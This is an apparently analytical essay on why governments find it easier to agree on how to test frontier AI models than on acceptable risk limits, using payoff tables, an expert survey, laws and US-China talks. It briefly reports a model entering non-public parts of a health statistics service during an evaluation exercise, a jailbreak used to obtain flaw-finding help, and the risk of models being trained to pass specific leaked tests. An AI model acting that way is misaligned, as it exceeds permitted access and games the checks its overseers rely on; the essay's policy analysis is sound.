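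A test result can also lead to action when no one has agreed on a limit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers for about three weeks. The government lifted the order on 30 June, with conditions, partly because CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

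So the third premise accurately describes the Network's text but doesn't reliably predict what governments do with results. Five choices about measurement illustrate the possible consequences.

### Strong or weak elicitation

Suppose States A and B have agreed to block the release of any model that scores above 40%. State A's leading model scores 25% with a simple prompt and a small token budget, but 45% with careful prompting and a large budget. Neither score is a mistake, but the first would allow the developer to release the model and the second would block it.

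Gaps of this size are realistic. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an evaluation organisation, which found that results on certain agentic tasks varied much more with elicitation than between versions of a model.

Weak elicitation favours A, whose developers are closest to the limit. Strong elicitation favours B, because it holds back a competitor and because B's citizens would also suffer if a dangerous model got out. But when A's developers advertise their model's coding skills, they will want the strongest elicitation they can get.

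A and B might try to offset the effect by moving the limit. If A accepts strong elicitation, B could agree to raise the limit to 50%. This works for a single model, but elicitation can help some models more than others. Suppose B's best model scores 35% on the weak test and 38% on the strong one.

| | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| **A's model** | 25% | 45% |
| **B's model** | 35% | 38% |

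On the strong test, a 40% limit stops A's model and allows B's. No limit on the weak test can do the same, because any limit low enough to stop A's model, at 25%, also stops B's, at 35%. The choice of method determines whose model looks more dangerous, and negotiating over the limit can't change that.

Even a purely statistical convention can affect which models are released. The Network's members agree that evaluators should report uncertainty. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, which is roughly where its score would fall on other sets of similar questions. By the same calculation, every score from 31 to 49 out of 100 has an interval that includes the 40% limit. Even if A and B agree on these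 intervals, B could block all those models because they may be over the limit, and A could release them all because nobody has shown that they are. Careful elicitation widens the intervals if questions are scarce. If the evaluator uses 75 of the 100 questions for tuning, a model that solves 11 of the remaining 25 has an interval of about 27% to 63%.

### Whether to use risk models

The Network's members see the appeal of risk models, which can tie a test to a concrete scenario. But participants in their discussions pointed out that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, aren't designed to measure risk. General agreement on risk assessment seems to have been easier to reach. According to the European Commission, the Network was due to endorse a joint statement on risk assessment in November 2024, which the EU's AI Office coordinated with the UK.

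A government that has to enforce a law about risk needs to know what a test score implies about real-world risk. The EU has to do this under the AI Act, and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* announces that the consultancy will build risk models and matching evaluations to support enforcement. Once the Commission has paid for these models, it will presumably want international tests to fit them. A government that mainly wants to help businesses choose AI products has less use for a risk model, and may prefer not to have one because a published estimate of 80 million dollars in added damage would be awkward to ignore.

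Whether a government wants a risk model depends on the answer it expects, not just on how strict it is. Suppose A's AI model scores 45%, but a risk model suggests that it would add only 16 million dollars of damage a year, because few criminals could use the skill. In that case A wants the risk model, and B would rather rely on the raw score. The expected answer also depends heavily on whose experts supply the estimates.

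### The baseline for marginal risk

Suppose existing AI models already add 60 million dollars a year to expected damage from cyberattacks, compared with a world without AI, and a new model would raise this to 70 million. The new model's marginal risk is 10 million relative to existing models, while the total AI contribution is 70 million relative to no AI. If the agreed cap is 50 million, the model could be released under the first baseline but not under the second.

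Developers and researchers use both. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without language models and adds their effect. Microsoft's framework also considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this because it makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with other models, but not as the only comparison.

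A sensible reason to use existing models as the baseline is that blocking a new model prevents very little harm if criminals can already download one that is equally good. Ziosi and colleagues mention a similar principle that European transport regulators use, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But a new train has to match the safety of the old one, whereas a new AI model may add a little risk to whatever its predecessors have already added. Both baselines are reasonable, and evaluators could easily report both figures, but governments would still have to decide which figure the cap applies to.

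A developer that is catching up benefits from the existing-model baseline. Its new model does roughly what others already do, so its marginal risk is close to zero, whereas the whole increase counted against the developer that first reached that level. If the baseline were a world without AI, the latecomer could be blocked for a capability that its rival already sells. B's developers are behind, so B has a commercial reason to want the baseline that allows more total risk.

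Leaders may want it too, once someone has caught up. In the June dispute, Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak. Riegler and colleagues conclude that the two sides were arguing about measurement, since they had no shared way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what was already available. Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 scale of jailbreak severity, which it is developing with partner organisations. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time. This rule is defensible, and it uses the same baseline Anthropic relied on in June.

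The choice of comparison can remove whole categories of risk from an assessment. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. The framework lists the risks that open release makes worse than proprietary release. It leaves out loss of control over an AI system because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. (A companion framework covers loss of control for frontier models in general.) Comparing open release with proprietary release suits a company that releases open models. But the framework also calls for stricter triggers for open models than for closed ones, so self-interest doesn't explain everything in it.

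### Models or whole systems

The Network's members agree on the need to test whole AI systems, but not yet on how to do it. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, with all its filters and tools in place. It warns that the results are hard to compare because they depend so much on what the system is for. For example, a medical assistant and a refund chatbot can run on the same model and fail in very different ways.

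For dangerous capabilities, the choice between testing the bare model and testing the whole system affects closed and open developers differently. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can place filters between the model and the user, which improve its results on a system test. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and a fair system test has to account for that. Testing the bare model treats both kinds of developer alike. If countries consider only their own industries, those whose companies sell access to closed models should therefore prefer system tests, and those whose companies publish their weights should prefer model tests.

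The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, can also make the model more dangerous. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model passed between about 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on its harness. If governments test only bare models, a company that builds a powerful harness around someone else's model may never face a test. If they test models together with their harnesses, someone has to pay for testing each new combination. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty should fall on whoever builds the harness, but find that the EU's AI Act has no role that clearly fits such a company.

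### How much to share

Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish by default but hold back test questions that explain how to build weapons, descriptions of working jailbreaks, and part of any test set, since developers might otherwise train new models on it. Evaluators can share more detail with trusted bodies, including the Network's members, and still more with the developer whose model has the flaw.

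The institutes that work most closely with developers presumably hold most of the sensitive material. Other institutes would like to see it because they can't repeat a test without its questions. A government outside the Network, such as China's, would have to take many results on trust or build its own tests, which might give different answers. Secrecy helps developers when it protects their products but hurts them when they want to challenge a bad result.

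Sharing test questions also creates a temptation to leak them. All the members benefit if the questions stay secret, but a government could quietly pass them to its own developers, whose models would then do better on tests of skill or learn to refuse the specific dangerous questions that testers ask. There is no sign that any member has done this. Still, a government that leaks can gain while the others comply, so the payoffs look more like those for keeping to a limit than those for choosing a token budget.

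### Do the stakes arrive only with a limit?

Someone who thinks measurement is pure coordination can accept all five cases and reply that the limits cause the trouble. Without the 40% limit, A's developer wouldn't much mind whether its model scored 25% or 45%. The chemicals talks fit this reply quite well, since governments agreed on how laboratories should work but disagreed about which tests to demand. On this view, governments should settle methods now, while nothing depends on them.

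But governments can anticipate a release limit. If a government expects one in three years, and expects it to use whatever test already exists, it has a reason to argue about the test today. Fearon's work on bargaining implies that patient governments will hold out hardest over terms they expect to last. NIST's announcement hints at this. In it, NIST says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and that it wants testing practices that reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Agencies write such sentences partly for readers at home, so this is weak evidence about what CAISI asks for in meetings, but it does suggest that NIST sees these talks as more than a choice between equally good conventions.

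If the members were already bargaining hard, though, the guidance would probably have taken longer. They discussed automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025 and had a finished document by July. They may have moved quickly by leaving out contentious topics such as interpretation, safeguard tests and uplift studies, which all bear directly on how dangerous a model is. The Network says it started with automated tests because they are likely to be among the first that new evaluators run. Its plan to work on agentic tests next supports this. Both explanations could be true. Later guidance that required a particular elicitation effort or baseline, instead of asking evaluators to report the one they used, would be stronger evidence of bargaining, because some member would have had to give way.

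A government can bargain early only if it knows which method will favour it, and that can be hard to predict. In the baseline case, a country may want one baseline while it is catching up and the other once it leads. Urpelainen found that agreement came easily where governments were more or less indifferent between the options. Uncertainty about the future could have a similar effect. The effects of elicitation are easier to predict, because strong testing will usually push the most capable models over a limit first, and A knows whose models those are. Early bargaining, if it happens at all, is therefore most likely to be over elicitation.

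### Which parts are coordination

The answer depends on the choice in question and on whether anyone has to act on the score.

| Choice | When no duty depends on the score | When a duty depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, logs, report formats | Pure coordination | Pure coordination |
| Elicitation effort | Coordination, with some conflict over cost | Distributional conflict, and a temptation to test weakly |
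| Use of risk models | Mild conflict, since an estimate creates pressure to act | Distributional conflict |
| Baseline for marginal risk | Coordination, since evaluators can report several | Distributional conflict |
| Model or whole system | Coordination, with some conflict over cost | Distributional conflict |
| Sharing secret test material | Some temptation to exploit it | A stronger temptation |

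Most of what the Network has agreed so far either belongs in the first row or is a promise to disclose the choices in the other rows. The pure-coordination view is close to right about these agreements, but it is wrong about the full common method that governments would need to apply one limit to everybody's models.

Governments can agree on a shared method and keep to it despite distributional conflict, as long as each still prefers having comparable results to not having them. Compliance with an agreed baseline is easy to check, because anyone who reads the report can see which one the evaluator used. But a government can break an agreement about elicitation effort or secret test questions without the others noticing, so those agreements may need some way to check that testers are complying, such as letting another member's institute repeat the test.

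## Why agreement on acceptable risk levels is harder

Suppose States A and B fully agree on how to measure risk. They use strong elicitation and the same questions, and both accept that A's best model scores 45% and B's scores 38%. They still have to agree on a limit, and B proposes 40%.

That limit would cost A a product today. It would cost B nothing until its developers gain a few more points. A limit binds first on whoever is closest to it, so two governments that fear the same harm equally can face very different bills. B even gets something extra, because its developers can catch up while A's wait. (The effect can also run the other way. If the limit covers only release, A's developers can keep using the 45% model inside the company, perhaps to build the next one, and B may come to see the limit as protection for A's lead.)

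### Where the temptation comes from

Say that A's model would earn A 50 million dollars a year and add 80 million dollars a year of damage from cyberattacks, which was the estimate of the more worried of the two invented experts. Criminals attack across borders, so half of the damage falls on A and half on B. By releasing the model, A gains 50 million and loses 40 million, which leaves it 10 million ahead. B loses 40 million. If B's developers can soon build an equivalent model, and the damage simply adds up, the payoffs in millions of dollars a year are:

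| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −40, 10 |
| **A releases** | 10, −40 | −30, −30 |

This is the prisoners' dilemma again, but now the payoffs follow from who gets the profit and who suffers the damage. If B holds back, A saves 40 million a year, whether or not A also holds back. A is therefore 10 million better off releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both release, each is 30 million worse off than if both had held back.

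More generally, let *b* be what a country gains from releasing a model, *h* the total damage, and *s* the share of the damage that falls at home. The country wants to release the model when *b* > *s* × *h*, but the world as a whole loses when *b* < *h*. The country's interest therefore conflicts with the world's when *b* is between *s* × *h* and *h*, here between 40 and 80 million. This range widens as more countries share the damage. If ten countries shared it equally, A would bear only 8 million, and the conflict would arise for any model worth between 8 and 80 million.

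A country may also gain much more than profit from its AI labs. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American labs need to keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will see a limit on its own labs as a loss of safety, even if it accepts every estimate of the damage those labs could cause.

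Breaches are also hard to see. The yearly game between A and B, in which *w* is the weight on next year's payoff, assumed that B notices every breach. Suppose B notices only with probability *q*. By breaching, A gains 1 this year. With probability *q* it then loses 2 in every later year, because its payoff falls from 3 to 1. Complying is at least as good when

*q* × 2*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1, which gives *w* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*)

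If B is certain to notice, *w* has to be at least one third, as before. If B has a 25% chance of noticing, *w* has to be at least two thirds, and if B has a 10% chance, it has to be at least 83%.

Violations of some limits are easier to detect than others. Everyone can see that a company has released a model, but outsiders can't see whether its testers tried hard enough to push the score above 40%. Training a model, or using it inside the company, is much easier to hide than releasing it. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that some recent hacking incidents involving AI models are known only because the companies reported them. If the US government relies on company reports to learn about American models, the Chinese government probably won't learn much more about them.

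### Would a state keep the limit anyway?

In some cases, A would keep a limit for its own safety whatever B did, just as governments often ban dangerous products at home without a treaty. If A's model were worth only 20 million dollars a year, A would lose 40 million at home by releasing it and would hold it back without any promise from B. This may help explain why the European Union and California passed AI laws without waiting for other countries to match them.

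But a limit that A chooses in its own interest is too loose for everyone else. A will block models worth less than 40 million but release those worth between 40 and 80 million, even though the two countries together lose from each of those releases. Countries will set some limits out of self-interest, but they need an agreement to block models like these.

The damage A's release would add also depends on what B has already done. Suppose B has released an equivalent model, so criminals have most of what they want. A's release now adds perhaps 10 million of damage instead of 80 million, and only 5 million of that falls on A. A therefore gains by releasing a model it would otherwise have held back, since the model earns 20 million and costs A 5 million. B can reason the same way. This is an assurance game, because each would keep to the limit as long as the other did, and a single release can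 lead both to abandon it.

The objection is strongest for dangers that would ruin everyone, including the country that crossed the limit, because that country would have little to gain by crossing it. Most of the risks that governments now test for, such as cyberattacks, are much less certain to harm the country responsible.

### Where the limit lies, what must follow and who pays

Calls for governments to "agree on red lines" tend to combine three disputes: what number to set as the limit, what a developer must do when its model exceeds that number, and who bears the cost.

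Whether a government accepts a limit depends partly on what the developer must do when a model crosses it. A government might accept a limit of 30% if the developer only has to notify both governments, but refuse a looser limit of 60% if the developer has to stop training. If two governments announce a shared limit and leave the required response for later, they have postponed most of their disagreement.

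In principle, A and B could negotiate over the cost. In the example, A makes a net gain of 10 million dollars by releasing its model, and B loses 40 million. If B paid A 25 million a year to hold the model back, A would have 25 million instead of 10, and B would lose 25 million instead of 40. Any payment between 10 and 40 million leaves both better off than if A releases. But they would have to agree on the amount, and each may hold out for a better deal. B would also have to believe that the model is worth 50 million to A and that A didn't build it to get paid for shelving it.

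A leading country could compensate a lagging one for restraint with access to its chips or models instead of cash. The United States and China are moving away from such a deal. AsiaOne reported that in the week of their November 2026 summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

### What became of the Seoul pledge

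At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement committing them to identify shared risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes these as the points at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. The statement mentioned models that could evade human oversight or help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan, but not China. They planned to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

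The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. Its closing declaration was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. By then, however, several companies that had made their own pledge in Seoul, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, had published safety frameworks with thresholds they had chosen themselves.

In the same statement, the ministers in Seoul promised that their AI safety institutes would share best practice and evaluation data sets, and would work towards compatible testing guidelines. Agreement on measurement and agreement on acceptable risk can therefore be compared from the same starting point. The Network followed within six months of the promise about testing, and later produced eight points of consensus and its first guidance document. The promise about thresholds was followed by an expert survey, a public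 consultation and a workshop.

The comparison is imperfect. The institutes already had staff to do testing, but nobody had the job of drafting thresholds. Even with only ten members, the Network took 20 months to finish its first guidance, so nine months was probably too short for the harder task. A new US administration that was unenthusiastic about AI regulation also took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Still, governments have not published a shared threshold in the almost two years since the summit.

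The promise was also easy for most of the 28 signatories to make, because few of them host a frontier developer and a strict limit would have affected them very little. The United States had by far the most to lose from such a limit.

### What experts could agree on

The survey shows where agreement stops even among people who don't negotiate for governments. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of them (44%) took part. They rated 98 statements from −2, for strong disagreement, to 2, for strong agreement, and could skip any of them. (The paper counts 116 people who finished and 55 who didn't, which makes 171, so at least one of these figures is slightly off.)

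| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Companies should disclose publicly that a model has exceeded a threshold | 0.81 |
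| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| A company may not release a model that exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |

The most popular response to a crossed risk threshold was to take more measurements. A strict ban on release received an average rating of exactly zero, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to the unreliability of methods for estimating risk. That unreliability is a sensible reason to be cautious about strict rules, but it also means that a government reluctant to stop its own developer will always have a respectable argument for doing another test first.

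Participants supported a pause more strongly when the company had fewer alternatives. Agreement that a company should pause averaged 0.83 if it had exceeded a capability threshold and couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and 1.27 if it had crossed a red line. But crossing a red line is unacceptable by definition, so agreeing to pause there adds little. Participants also broadly agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and a government would need to know this to apply the capability-threshold rule.

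Respondents were no closer to agreement on how to choose the numbers. Asking experts (0.63), borrowing from other industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59) had similar average scores as ways of setting a risk threshold. Using the risks that people already accept in everyday life, such as driving, averaged −0.02. These methods could easily give thresholds that differ by a factor of a hundred. When asked whether thresholds should be numerical, 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement.

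Participants from the private sector, who would bear more of the burden, were less supportive of several proposals. They rated the proposal that companies should notify an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold at 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They rated using training compute to select models for closer scrutiny at −0.17, compared with 0.79 for the others. This fits the argument that a limit is less attractive to those it binds, but the evidence is weak. Only roughly 25 participants, about a fifth of those who named their sector, worked in private companies, and they may also know more about how poorly compute tracks danger.

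The answers are now two years old, and Schuett and colleagues call them a snapshot. About 61% of the participants who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Nobody asked participants directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and some may have misread the questions. For example, "future-proof", one of the most popular qualities, could mean that a threshold should survive technological change or that it should be updated often. Most importantly, the participants were experts giving opinions, and none of them had to tell a company to stop.

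This may be why scientists from rival countries have agreed on limits while their governments have not. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines, which the survey paper reproduces. One is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A government would still have to decide how large a loss counts as serious and which current models it would have to withdraw.

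### Would one in a billion work for AI?

If people can't agree on a new limit for AI risk, they might be able to adopt an existing one from another field, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. AISI and the OECD discussed this idea at the Paris summit with people from the aviation and nuclear industries, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office, among others.

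According to the organisers' account of the workshop, participants doubted that anyone could set a similar figure for AI yet. They pointed out that frontier systems are new and keep changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that general-purpose systems could cause harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Some disagreed, noting that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

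The pushback is fair, but practical difficulties remain. One is that it isn't obvious what unit should replace the flight-hour. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would expect one such failure in a century. If the unit for AI were a single answer, and a popular chatbot gave a billion answers a day, the same limit would allow one catastrophe a day. If the unit were a year of a model's use, the limit would allow one catastrophe in a billion years, which no developer could ever demonstrate.

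Aircraft makers calculate their figure of one failure in a billion hours from the failure rates of the parts, because demonstrating it by flying would take about 3 billion hours without a failure for 95% confidence. If two independent systems each fail in one hour out of 32,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Multiplying failure rates this way is much less reliable for AI misuse, because an attacker who has beaten one filter will keep looking for a prompt that also beats the next. The filters' failures are therefore not independent, and the true risk could be far higher than the product of their failure rates.

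A regulator could still set a numerical limit on risk before anyone can check whether developers meet it, and treat it as a goal for them to work towards. This might help within one country, but it would be nearly useless between rival countries, since neither could tell whether the other had met the limit.

Participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger, because the evidence differs so much. Cybercrime is an established problem with a record to study, while risks from autonomous AI are newer. The organisers closed with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, although governments had hoped to have proposals for that summit.

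### The limits now in law

Legislators have still set some limits. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets its bar for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and forbade developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought the definition of harm into line with California's and removed the ban on releasing such models.

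| Law | Kind of limit | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training-compute threshold | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Training-compute threshold for coverage, plus a definition of severity | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Severity in numbers, probability in words | Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
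| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's |

None of the three laws now in place contains a full risk threshold, because none gives a probability for the harm. New York's first version came closest, but legislators kept its number for how bad a catastrophe has to be and dropped its rule about what a developer must then do.

The two compute thresholds illustrate how regulators can agree on a measure but not on a limit. Training compute is about the easiest quantity in AI to define, and the EU and California count it in the same unit. Yet the EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations and California at 10^26, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is subject to the EU's duties but not California's. (A US executive order, since rescinded, also used 10^26.) The two laws impose different requirements, which may explain part of the difference.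 But hardly any of the companies that train such models are European, so a low threshold burdens the EU's own industry less.

The laws leave most of the detail to developers. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. When Schuett and colleagues asked who should set thresholds, leaving it solely to AI companies got the lowest rating of all 98 statements (−1.43). Leaving it to governments alone also rated poorly (−0.42). Most participants wanted panels that also included civil society, academics and the people affected, but no country has yet given the decision to such a panel.

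### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers face the same temptation as states, and they have been unusually open about it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the release, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

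Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework describes the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and warns that some safeguards lose much of their value if only one company adopts them. The company's own adoption may therefore depend on whether others adopt something similar.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to delay development only under conditions that include Anthropic being in the lead.

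These clauses follow from the arithmetic above and need not be cynical. Once a rival has released an equivalent model, a company loses almost as much by holding back as it did before, but prevents much less harm. OpenAI's last condition would slow a race without stopping it. If two companies each promise to stay slightly safer than the other, both can keep the promise only by improving. If each instead reacts to a third company that has no safeguards, both could be "more protective than the rival" with very weak safeguards.

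The clauses also make every developer's limit depend on its guess about the others. A company that wrongly believes a rival has dropped safeguards may lower its own, and the rival may then respond to that real change. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first helps protect against this, provided OpenAI can find out what safeguards a competitor uses.

Companies that won't stop alone say they would like to slow down together. In September 2026, as Al-Sayed recounts, Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower AI progress, and the chief executives of other AI companies supported the idea. The Trump administration rebuked developers for such talk and gave the need to outpace China as a reason to press ahead. The US government could make the companies slow down together, but it has much the same problem with China that each company has with its competitors.

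### The US-China channel as a test

A limit that only requires sending a message would be easier to agree on. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives each of these one sentence. The White House announced both measures but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

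For the channel to work, someone has to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. This alert level is a threshold, but crossing it requires only a report. Nobody has to withdraw a model or stop training one, so it should be the quickest limit for the two countries to agree on.

In September, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China AI channel or what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). By 17 November, the two governments' statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bessent had named some topics that the American side expected to discuss, including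 checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary did not list them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement in principle on guardrails but gave no details. No alert level appeared in the public accounts of the meeting. The governments may have discussed one privately, and two months is a short time in diplomacy, so the effort has started slowly but has not yet failed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

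Even sending a message has drawbacks, which may be part of the reason. EconoTimes also describes an incident from June 2026, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, an American official could reasonably have said that nothing happened, while a Chinese official could reasonably have said that an American AI system had broken into a government computer. A prompt warning might have prevented the Chinese official from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the sender would also have been admitting that an American company had lost control of its model, and giving a rival information about what that model can do.

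The usual precedent is the two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. Al-Sayed points out that these centers send notifications under arms control agreements about the governments' own actions. The agreements specify what officials must report. The AI channel has no such agreement, and most incidents will happen inside private companies that the US government has only encouraged to share their models. An agreed alert level would not help much if the government that had to send the alert learned of the incident months later.

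One limit did come out of Shenzhen, according to Bessent. AsiaOne reported that he said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why they could agree. Neither leader wants a machine to start a war for him, so neither gives up much by promising to prevent it. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the two governments have not explained how the understanding will work. An operation that one of them considers minor may also look major to the other.

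## How shared measurements could make limits easier to agree

Testing models together could make it easier for States A and B to agree on a limit, though the tests can't settle how much risk is acceptable. The tests might show both governments where a serious danger begins, or help each catch the other breaking the limit. They might also give negotiators a common unit for comparing proposals.

### Knowing where the danger begins

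Suppose everyone knew that releasing any model with a score above 60% would cause a disaster, and that the country responsible would lose more from the disaster than it gained from the release. A would then stay below 60% for its own sake, provided it expected B to do the same, and neither would need to inspect or punish the other.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this reasoning in a laboratory. They had climate change in mind but didn't tell the participants. They put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student had 11 euros to spend on poker chips for the group and another 20 euros that could only cover losses. A student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member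 lost 15 euros.

An equal share of 15 chips cost 6 euros. A student who bought none while the other nine bought their shares would save those 6 euros but lose 75 cents in chip payments and another 15 euros because the group would miss the threshold. Anyone who expected the others to buy their shares therefore did best by doing the same. Everyone buying nothing was also an equilibrium, since one student alone could not reach the 150-chip threshold. But each student finished with 32.50 euros if everyone bought an equal share and 16 if no one bought any, so this was a coordination problem with an obvious answer. The students could also exchange non-binding proposals and pledges before buying chips.

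In another version, the students knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. A computerised wheel picked it after they had bought their chips. Each chip beyond the hundredth reduced the chance of missing the threshold by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to each student, or 20 cents with the chip payment. The group gained 2 euros from the chip, but the buyer paid 1 euro and got back only 20 cents. This is a collaboration problem, like the one A and B face when each is tempted to release its model.

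Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. In a version where the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, even the smallest loss was larger than the 5.25 euros a student could save by buying nothing.

| What the students knew | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss 15 euros | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
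| Threshold 150, loss 10–20 euros | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss 15 euros | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss 10–20 euros | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Both failures with a known threshold happened because one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed, students proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips instead of 152. But 82% then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. When students knew both the threshold and the loss, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged.

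### How precise does the knowledge have to be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, repeated the game with narrower ranges. Their theory predicts exactly where cooperation should break down. Suppose the others have bought enough chips to cover their part of the top of the range. A student who drops one expensive chip saves 95 cents, after the lost chip payment, and raises the chance of losing 15 euros by one divided by the width of the range. The student should therefore keep buying when

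15/width ≥ 0.95, which gives width ≤ 15.8 chips

| Threshold | Predicted to succeed? | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | Yes | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | No | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | No | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | No | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. (The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so these are probably the same sessions.)

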